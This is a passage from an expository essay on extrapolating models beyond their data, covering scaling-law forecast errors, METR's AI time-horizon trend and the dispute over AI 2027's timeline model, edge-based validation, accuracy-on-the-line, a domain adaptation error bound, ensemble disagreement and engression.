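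Repeated text generally makes forecasting harder. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a curve to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with up to 600 million, some of which saw the same text 64 times. The typical error rose from about 5% on the fitted runs to 8% on the withheld ones. The paper says its law "transfers cleanly", but an 8% error is twice the reduction in loss that came from doubling the training data in one experiment cited by Choshen and colleagues.

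Even a 1% error in the loss can be large compared with the improvement still possible. In the worked example, the floor makes up 96% of the loss at $x = 10{,}000$, and only 0.063 lies above it. A 1% error in the loss there is 0.018, more than a quarter of that 0.063.

Unlike Hooke's law, which holds up to a known elastic limit, scaling laws have no known point at which they stop holding. Barkeshli and colleagues found scaling laws in transformers trained on random walks through a random network, data with no power laws. This challenges the popular explanation that the loss follows a power law because language itself contains power laws, such as the frequencies of words. Confidence in a forecast therefore rests mostly on how well similar curves have predicted the loss of similar models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists changes that can break the pattern, including a shift in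 the data and contamination of the test text. It advises developers to look for a trend in the curve's prediction errors, which can indicate that the formula has the wrong shape.

Researchers who can accurately forecast a model's loss may still not know what the model will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. In the driving study, the error in predicted paths kept falling as the data grew to 8,192 hours, but the average distance between failures in a simulator stopped improving after 256 hours, at about one kilometer. To forecast abilities, researchers often fit curves directly to measures of them, such as the length of tasks that AI can complete.

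## The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress with the 50% time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced. Forecasters often extend METR's chart of this measure years into the future. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours.

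### From test results to a trend line

The chart combines two fits. The first turns an AI's successes and failures into a horizon. In early 2026, METR's test suite had about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which would take a person between one second and more than 20 hours. Each AI attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

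$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as $t$ grows. If $h$ is 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the AI should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The second fit is a straight line through the logarithms of the leading models' horizons,

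$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{m}{T},$$

where $m$ is a model's release date in months and $T$ the doubling time. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. Ziegler and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the exponential fitted the data much better than linear growth, and also better than a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. METR decided against an S-curve, which levels off, because it had seen no slowdown and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

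### Four trends with nearly the same score

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) combines the two fits in a Bayesian model like those examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. Each AI has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that tends to rise with the time a person needs, though tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Ability follows one of four trends over time. A linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic trend means faster-than-exponential growth. Under a power law, ability growth can speed up or slow down, and under a saturating trend, ability levels off.

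The post compares the four trends by ELPD-LOO, a score that estimates how well a model predicts results it has not seen. In principle, the analyst leaves out each result in turn, fits the model to the rest and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the missing result. The score is the sum of these logarithms, and higher is better. The four trends scored within about 6 points of each other. If there were 3,000 results, a 6-point gap would mean that one trend gave the typical result a probability only 0.2% higher than another did.

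Their forecasts differ by years:

| Trend in ability | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | – |

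This is the underdetermination problem again. The score is a kind of held-out error, but the held-out results come from the same period as the rest, when all four trends nearly agree. Withholding the newest AIs would have been a harder test, much like withholding the largest runs when testing a scaling law. The post also fits a trend that becomes infinite at some date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the one assumed at the start. The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

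A METR staff member replied that the main analysis left out the early models, although METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The staff member guessed that the linear trend and a power law slightly faster than linear would fit the whole period best. When the author refitted all four trends to all the data, the gap between their scores shrank to about 3 points, even though a longer period makes differently shaped trends easier to tell apart. The older models add a visible bend that no single smooth trend follows well. The author did not try two straight lines joined at the bend, and doubts that such old data are much use for forecasting.

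Part of the bend may come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. At a seven-month doubling time, the leading models would have moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between about 2022 and late 2024. This could explain some of the rapid growth in those years, but not rapid growth at horizons of several hours.

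### The dispute over AI 2027

The fit doesn't determine the shape of the trend, so forecasters have to choose it for other reasons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. The group used a timelines model to forecast when a company would have an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

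One version of the model extended METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. The horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double. The forecasters gave a large weight, 45%, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take

$$4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months},$$

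after which the horizon is infinite.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, fitted two superexponential curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. They fitted almost equally well, but the curve with the shape used in *AI 2027* reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. titotal also pointed out that the date when the horizon becomes infinite in the forecasters' formula doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so starting from a nanosecond would give the same date.

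The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit, and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for its own. It relied on two other arguments:

1. An AI far better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If AI reaches that level after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.
2. Long projects depend mainly on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one project to another better than specialist knowledge does, so later doublings should be easier.

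It also answered the nanosecond objection by arguing that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling.

Both arguments are open to question. METR measures an AI's success rate, not whether it beats people. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length could therefore still fail more often on longer tasks and have a finite horizon. The original *AI 2027* write-up acknowledged this. titotal replied to the second argument that AI learns from examples, and that there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks.

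titotal showed that a good fit to 11 points is no reason to prefer the *AI 2027* curve, but this does not show that the curve is wrong. The forecasters' arguments give some reason to expect superexponential growth eventually. They don't establish when it starts or how strong it is, and the forecasters accept that growth could stay close to exponential until late. They chose the 10% figure, and later one of about 8%, partly from intuition about how much harder long projects are. One of the main authors of the time-horizon paper at METR notes that changing this number alone can move the group's forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2050. Nobody has yet observed an AI with a horizon of years to check the number against.

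titotal and another critic also found mistakes in the model. Correcting these and making other improvements moved one forecaster's median date from August 2027 to November 2029.

### Measurements in November 2026

If the horizon was about one hour in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 7 hours by November 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives 32. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A news article citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), gave a looser and higher figure, describing tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. The seven-month trend fit six years of data smoothly, but after 20 months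 its forecast was too low by a factor of almost four, or more than five if the horizon was 40 hours.

Forecasts that gave more weight to recent data did better. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Applied from March 2025, the 135-day rate gives a task length of 23 hours by November 2026. But forecasts can also give recent data too much weight. The *AI 2027* write-up cited a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, based on few models, which would have given 52 hours over the same period.

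By early 2026, the choice of rate mattered less because the forecast covered less time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes a forecast for the end of 2026 with a median of 24 hours and a middle range of about 15 to 40 hours. It explains that this forecast seemed too low within weeks, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A horizon of 27 hours in November would be close to the original median, and 40 hours would be at the top of the range.

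The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks. The old suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for them are mostly estimates, according to Faisal. Even in the old suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In METR's analysis of the old suite, 80% of estimated lengths were within a factor of four of the true length.

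If all the human times were wrong by the same factor, every horizon would shift but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect the doubling time more if it applied only to the new tasks. A rise from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months, and a rise to 40 hours implies 3.8 months. If the new tasks' lengths were 2.3 times too high compared with the old ones, 27 hours would be about 12 on the old scale and 40 hours about 17, and the average doubling times would be 5.6 and 4.9 months.

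Results on the old suite are also evidence against the seven-month trend. The trend predicts about 3 hours for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, but METR measured about 12 hours for that model. METR measured about 7 hours when it counted only the private tasks, which AI developers are less likely to have seen.

The new measurements are much less useful for settling the dispute over superexponential growth. A projection can start from a horizon of one hour in March 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, leaving out any effect of AI on the speed of research.

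| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Horizon in November 2026 | Date of an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 22 hours | never |
| 5% shorter | 30 hours | September 2032 |
| 10% shorter | 48 hours | December 2028 |

METR's horizons have usually been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, so either 27 or 40 hours is compatible with all three rows. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the average doubling time over the 20 months, whichever figure is used, as would be expected from the second and third rows. But the difference is small, and the change of tasks could also explain it.

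*METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributes the recent pace of growth to developers spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth showed no sign of slowing by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months.

Extending the trend to ordinary work means extrapolating to a different kind of task as well as to later dates. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the METR-style estimates from a general index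 of AI capability, so the ratios depend on that conversion. Even if the ratios are several times too large, a forecast that was right about METR's tasks would still greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI can complete reliably.

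## Signs of good extrapolation other than the training loss

Four trends fit METR's data almost equally well, so forecasters had to choose among them on other grounds. Analysts in many fields have the same problem and have looked for evidence that predicts extrapolation error better than the training loss does. Some of this evidence is specific to one field, such as energy conservation in atomic simulations, and some applies more widely.

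### Tests at the edge of the data

An analyst can withhold the data at the edge of the range, such as the latest months or the largest training runs, and fit the model to the rest. Ordinary cross-validation withholds a random part instead. The error on the withheld edge is an extrapolation error over a short distance.

The spring readings show how much the choice of held-out data can matter. Suppose the experimenter withholds the reading at 5 newtons and fits a straight line and a cubic to the other four. The cubic passes through all four readings, so its training loss is zero. On the extra readings at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 newtons, the two are about equally accurate, with held-out errors of 0.022 cm² for the line and 0.030 cm² for the cubic. But at 5 newtons, where the spring stretched 10.0 cm, the line predicts 9.85 cm and the cubic predicts 7.5 cm.

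*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) compared the two kinds of split on the problem of predicting a language model's benchmark score from a small share of the questions. Developers want to do this because running a model on the full benchmark is expensive. Bowyer and colleagues fitted several prediction methods to the results of a few dozen language models and tested the methods on other models. They preferred kernel ridge regression, which predicts the score from the answers to single questions and pairs of questions, with a penalty on large weights. On a set of science questions, it had a training error of 0.006, compared with 0.020 to 0.081 for three other methods.

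In the main tests, the fitted models covered the full range of scores, and kernel ridge regression usually predicted best on benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. When the researchers fitted the methods to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones, the best predictions came from a method from earlier work on this task, which had done worse in the main tests. Anyone who chose a method by its training error or its error on a random split would have picked the wrong one for forecasting the next generation of models.

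The fitted method tended to overestimate the scores of the weakest models and underestimate those of the strongest. Bowyer and colleagues therefore advise against using their selected questions on models far stronger or weaker than those used for fitting. A much stronger model may answer every selected question correctly, and it would then get the same predicted score as any other model that does.

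Withholding a cluster of related cases tests a different kind of extrapolation. When Bowyer and colleagues withheld whole families of language models, kernel ridge regression generally remained the best method, though by a smaller margin. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, includes a task that withholds whole countries, in which a model estimates household wealth in African villages and towns from satellite images. Field surveys are expensive, so such a model would be most useful in countries without them.

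*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a network to predict wealth using data from 13 countries and withheld ten others. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.902 on the training data, 0.868 on unseen places in the same countries and 0.830 in the withheld countries, so the predictions left 19%, 25% and 31% of the variation in wealth unexplained. A random split, which tests only on unseen places in the same countries, would have shown about half of this drop in accuracy. Even the correlation in the withheld countries may overstate how well the network predicts wealth, because a network can achieve part of it just by distinguishing urban places from rural ones. *WILDS* therefore calculates separate correlations for urban and rural places and scores models by the lower one.

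A third option is to withhold extreme values from training. In *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, Haq (2026) chose one input in each of three engineering datasets, such as the air temperature around a power plant. Haq trained the networks on the middle 60% of that input's values and tested them on the lowest and highest fifths.

A model that passes an edge test may still fail at greater distances or in other directions. A curve that follows the straight line as far as 5 newtons and then bends upward passes the spring test as well as the line does. The analyst will usually refit the model with the withheld reading included, so the next prediction lies beyond a new edge, where the model hasn't been tested.

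Success under one change in the data also doesn't guarantee success under another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested language models on several unfamiliar test sets for the same task to see whether success on one went with success on another. Models that do well on familiar data tend to do well everywhere, so the study first controlled for performance on familiar data. It then found no clear pattern. Performance on the same two test sets could be positively correlated for one language model and negatively correlated for another.

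### Comparing many models inside and outside the range

We can infer little about a single model's extrapolation error from its held-out error, but comparing many models can reveal a relation between the two. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data and on a different kind of data, then plotted one against the other.

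One task was a form of regression, in which networks estimated an object's position and orientation from a picture. The pictures were computer-generated, with one set of background textures for training and a different set for the second test. An estimate counted as correct if points on the object were off by less than 10% of its diameter on average. Across 39 networks, a straight line fit the relationship between accuracy on the two tests with an $R^2$ of 0.975.

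| Change in the data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, collected again by the same method | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images, later years and the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Object positions, new textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

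These lines relate transformed accuracies. Miller and colleagues replaced each accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. This stretches the scale near 100%, so 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33.

Accuracy can still fall when the line is precise. On another re-collected set of the small photographs, a standard network's accuracy fell by 8 to 9 percentage points. But a developer who knows the line can predict the drop, and within a dataset the line hardly moved when the researchers changed the size of the training set or the length of training.

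Miller and colleagues showed how such a line can arise in a simple model of the data. There are two classes, and the inputs of each scatter around a center, at $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. In the new data, the center moves to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then satisfies

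$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on the classifier, but it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$ and large $d$, old accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% become about 82%, 87% and 95%.

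The derivation needs a shift whose direction is unrelated to the classifiers, and noise that keeps its shape. Miller and colleagues tested the second condition by adding random noise to photographs. $R^2$ was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs, and 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) proves a counterpart for regression. For linear models with a penalty on large weights, the squared errors on old and new data are exactly linearly related in the limit of large problems, provided that only the distribution of the inputs changes.

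Miller and colleagues also found a task with no linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new data. Among networks with 95% held-out accuracy at detecting tumors in tissue images, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue, and the networks evidently differed in how much they relied on these details.

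A model with a lower training loss can even extrapolate worse, because its low error may depend on a pattern that changes. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) sets out conditions under which a linear model outperforms a flexible one in a new environment. For example, let $x$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let $y = x + 0.3(3x^2 - 1)$ in the training environment. A flexible model fits this exactly, while the best straight line, $y = x$, has a mean squared error of 0.072. If the curved part changes sign in the new environment, the line's error is still 0.072, but the flexible model's error rises from 0 to 0.288. If the straight part had changed instead, the line's error would have risen too.

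A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model on the old data but hurts it on the new. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with many irrelevant inputs can be enough to make accuracy on the old data negatively correlated with accuracy on the new.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the rising lines on so many benchmarks by arguing that the average over a mixed test set can hide groups for which the relation reverses. Suppose a tenth of the new images lack a background that a model uses as a shortcut. One model gets 90% of the ordinary images and 40% of the unusual ones right, for 85% overall. Another gets 95% and 20%, for 87.5% overall. The second model scores higher overall, but it makes a third more mistakes on the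 unusual images, the group that matters most.

To find such groups, the team trained thousands of models and searched for new examples that the most accurate models tended to get wrong. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they excluded examples that were simply hard to classify. This search would find some reversed groups by chance, but the finding is more convincing because the selected examples had recognizable features in common.

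*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, presented in 2026, argues that popular benchmarks can't test whether a model resists harmful changes in spurious correlations, because they don't contain such changes. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives theoretical conditions for a benchmark that can. The patterns that don't reflect causes must reverse in the new data or become much weaker relative to the noise. Benchmarks with such a reversal don't show a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

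Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to performance on new data when the patterns a model has learned change, though it is useful when the data differ in unrelated ways. In some cases, the size of the change predicts performance better. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied classifiers trained on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and varied how strongly the source was associated with the answer. Held-out accuracy on the worst-performing group did not predict worst-group accuracy on new data, but the strength of the association did. Classifiers generally performed better when the association in the new data was closer to its strength in training.

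Training accuracy is even less informative, since many networks reach nearly the same value. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) tested image networks whose training accuracies were all above 99% and whose held-out accuracies ranged from 88% to 95%. It then froze each network's internal features and trained a simple classifier on them to recognize new kinds of objects. Standard measures on the original data only weakly predicted how well the classifier performed. Some measures of how the network arranges the classes internally predicted this better.

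Even where a line exists, researchers need several models and some new data with known answers to find it. They can then use it to predict how another model will do under the same change, but not how any model will do under a change nobody has measured.

### A bound on the error for new data

A theorem might seem to avoid this need for new answers. The best-known result is by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For a classifier $h$ with two possible answers, whose error is the share of cases it gets wrong, it can be written as

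$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + D + \lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the error on the old data, which a held-out set can estimate. $D$ measures how much the inputs have changed, in a way that depends on the model class. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. Ben-David and colleagues write it as half of a distance between the two sets of inputs. $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single model in the class can achieve.

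The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the model that achieves this lowest total.

1. If $h$ is wrong about a new case, then either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree. The new error of $h$ is therefore at most the new error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which they disagree on new inputs.
2. By the definition of $D$, that rate is at most $D$ higher than their rate of disagreement on old inputs.
3. If they disagree on an old input, one of them is wrong about it. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the old error of $h$ plus the old error of $h^*$.
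4. Adding these up gives the old error of $h$, plus $D$, plus the old and new errors of $h^*$, which together are $\lambda$.

If the old error is 2%, $D$ is 5% and $\lambda$ is 3%, the new error is at most 10%. In principle, an analyst can estimate $D$ from inputs alone, because checking whether two models disagree doesn't require the right answer. But $\lambda$ includes an error on the new data, so measuring it requires new cases with known answers.

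No amount of unlabeled data can replace labeled examples from the new data. Suppose the old and new inputs have the same distribution, so $D$ is zero. If the old rule still holds, a good model has a low error on both the old and new data, and $\lambda$ is small. If every answer has reversed, a model that is right about an input in the old data is wrong about the same input in the new data. Its two errors then add up to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound is useless. We can't tell these two cases apart from unlabeled data, because the inputs are the same in both.

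$D$ is also large for extrapolation in the strict sense. Suppose the old inputs lie between 0 and 1, the new ones lie between 1 and 2, and each model outputs "yes" above some threshold. This is about the simplest model class there is, but $D$ is still 1, because models with thresholds at 1 and 2 agree on all the old inputs and disagree on all the new ones. Improving the fit lowers only the first term, so Adcock and colleagues used a multiplying factor instead.

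The lines that Miller and colleagues found don't follow from bounds of this kind. As they point out, such a bound makes the new accuracy predictable only when it must be close to the old one, but their models' new accuracies were both predictable and clearly lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives theory the more modest purpose of stating the assumptions that a prediction about new data needs. The inequality does this well, since it shows that an analyst who expects a low held-out error to carry over is assuming, among other things, that one model can be accurate on both the old data and the new.

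### Disagreement among models and distance from the data

Users often want a warning about a particular prediction, and there are ways to get one without knowing the right answer. One is to train several networks that differ only in their random starting points, known as an ensemble, and distrust the predictions on which they disagree. Another is to distrust predictions for inputs far from the training data.

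Disagreement among models can work well for comparing their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ways of predicting accuracy on unfamiliar images without labels. A score based on agreement among models had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.926 on artistic renderings of objects and 0.979 on microscope images of cells. However, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that methods of this kind rely only on evidence from the models under test, so a change in the data that biases the predictions also biases the estimate of their accuracy.

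Rocha and colleagues built a case in which both warnings fail. They again trained networks on $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$. The 1,200 training points were at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the center, and the test queries were between 2.2 and 4. A separate computer search for a short formula recovered the function from the training data alone.

The function's value depends only on $u = x^2 + y^2$, and it repeats whenever $u$ increases by $2\pi$, about 6.28. The training data cover values of $u$ from 1 to 4.84. A query at distance 3 has $u = 9$, and subtracting 6.28 gives 2.72, which is within the training range, so anyone who knows that the function repeats can look up the answer there. A query at distance 2.5 is closer to the data, but its $u$ is 6.25, and adding or subtracting multiples of $2\pi$ never brings it into the training range. The training data and the period together determine the answers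 to 56.3% of the distant queries.

| Queries | Average error of the ensemble | Disagreement relative to error | Average distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the repetition (56.3%) | 4.43 | 0.23 | 1.16 |
| Not settled (43.7%) | 4.21 | 0.24 | 0.82 |

The ensemble of six networks had large errors on both the settled queries, which the data could answer, and the unsettled ones, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. The networks' disagreement was less than a quarter of their error, so it made their predictions look more accurate than they were. In pairs of one settled and one unsettled query, the settled query was farther from the data about 69% of the time and had higher disagreement about 67% of the time. A user who abstained on the most distant queries would have discarded mainly settled ones.

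This test is less damaging to ensembles than it looks. The networks were wrong about the settled queries, so it was right to distrust them there. The measures failed at a different task, detecting whether someone who knew the rule could have answered. Knowledge of the rule also came partly from outside the data. The training points cover only 0.61 of a full repetition, so they never show the function repeating. The search found the sine because Rocha and colleagues had included it among the allowed operations. When they removed it, even the best formula missed by far more than the noise-free data could explain. If the recovered formula is right, it also determines the answers to the 43.7% of queries that the repetition alone leaves open.

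The ensemble's overconfidence is the more general problem. In a second test, Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks on $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the center. Outside the training range, the networks' disagreement was only 0.09 times their error. ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, and networks that have fitted the same edge of the data extrapolate in nearly the same direction. Their predictions agree because the networks share an inductive bias, so their agreement isn't evidence that this bias suits the function.

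Haq found the same overconfidence with small networks on a step function and a parabola. Outside the training range, the ensembles' squared errors grew much faster than the variance of their predictions, but the ensembles still ranked the difficult points reasonably well. Haq's alternative lets the input determine how widely the network's weights vary, and its variance matched its error much better on these two functions. On a sine wave, its variance also grew more slowly than its error, though it still ranked the points almost perfectly.

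Whether distance from the training data helps predict error depends on the function. If a model continues a parabola as a straight line, its error grows with distance from the data, so distance is a good warning. On a repeating function, distance is less reliable because inputs whose values the data can determine alternate with inputs whose values they can't. Disagreement between models is a reason for caution, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy unless the models differ in the assumptions that determine their predictions outside the training range.

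### Assumptions that make extrapolation solvable

Another approach is to find an assumption under which data inside the training range determine values outside it. Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen's method, engression, relies on an assumption about where the noise enters. It learns the whole distribution of possible answers at each input instead of only their average.

Most regression methods assume $Y = g(X) + \eta$, where $g$ is the unknown function and $\eta$ is random noise added to its output. Engression can assume instead that the noise affects the input:

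$$Y = g(X + \eta).$$

For example, a machine set to a temperature of 5 may actually run at anything from 4 to 6. If so, the results recorded at 5 contain information about $g$ up to 6. To work out which result came from which true temperature, engression assumes that $g$ always increases or always decreases.

Suppose that $g(x) = x^2$, the settings run from 2 to 5, and the noise is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The analyst knows only that $g$ increases and that the noise has a median of zero.

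1. At a setting of 3, the analyst finds that 90% of the results lie below 14.44.
2. At a setting of 3.8, the median result is also 14.44. Since $g$ preserves order, the noise must lie below 0.8 in 90% of cases.
3. At the highest setting, 5, 90% of the results lie below 33.64. By step 2, this is the value of $g$ at 5.8.
4. The analyst can therefore predict a median result of 33.64 at a setting of 5.8, where there are no data, and $5.8^2$ is indeed 33.64.

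An ordinary fit to the averages would discard this information. Engression therefore trains a network that takes the input and a random number and produces a possible result $T$. Its loss, as Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) explain in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, is the average of

$$|Y - T| - \tfrac12\,|T - T'|,$$

where $T$ and $T'$ are two independent results for the same input. The first part rewards results close to the observed one, and the second rewards variety, so the network can't just repeat a typical value. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest only when the network reproduces the true distribution.

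A low loss is useful here because the assumptions connect the two regions. It would not be informative if the noise entered after $g$, since the results at 5 would then scatter around $g(5)$ and would not depend on $g(5.8)$. Data inside the range can partly test where the noise enters, because noise in the input produces wider scatter where $g$ is steeper and ordinary added noise does not. But these data can't show that $g$ keeps increasing beyond the reach of the noise.

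The noise also limits how far engression can extrapolate. In the example, nothing is known about $g$ beyond 6. Normally distributed noise has no such limit in theory, but with a standard deviation of 1, only about one in 740 results at the edge of the training data would reflect $g$ more than 3 units beyond that edge. Šola and colleagues add that the usual neural networks for engression don't enforce all the assumptions behind its guarantees.

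Their own method applies the idea to combinations. For instance, it aims to predict the effect of two drugs together from training data on the effects of single drugs. Noise inside the function again makes the result depend on values that the single inputs never reach. *ANGLE* (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) extended engression to angles such as wind directions, where 359° and 1° are neighbors but an ordinary loss would treat them as far apart.

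Knowledge of the process can also bring new cases inside the training range. *Climate-invariant machine learning* (Tom Beucler and colleagues, 2024) does this for climate models. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes too large to represent individual clouds and storms, so researchers train neural networks to estimate their effects. In a warmer climate, temperature and humidity go beyond the values in the training data, and the networks extrapolate poorly.

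Beucler and colleagues replaced the raw inputs with physically equivalent ones whose range changes much less between climates. For humidity, they used relative humidity, the amount of water vapor in the air as a share of the most it can hold. Air can hold about 7% more vapor for each degree of warming. If the most humid air in the training data contains 20 grams of vapor per kilogram, air four degrees warmer with the same relative humidity contains about 26 grams, which is well outside the training range even though its relative humidity is still within range. They also replaced temperature with a measure of how buoyant a rising parcel of air would be. With the rescaled inputs, the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of climates in simulations from three atmospheric models.

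The rescaling makes $D$ in Ben-David's inequality small, but it can't by itself make $\lambda$ small, which requires storms to respond to relative humidity and buoyancy in the same way in both climates. Beucler and colleagues could check this against simulations of warmer climates, but there are no observations yet of the real future atmosphere to check it against.
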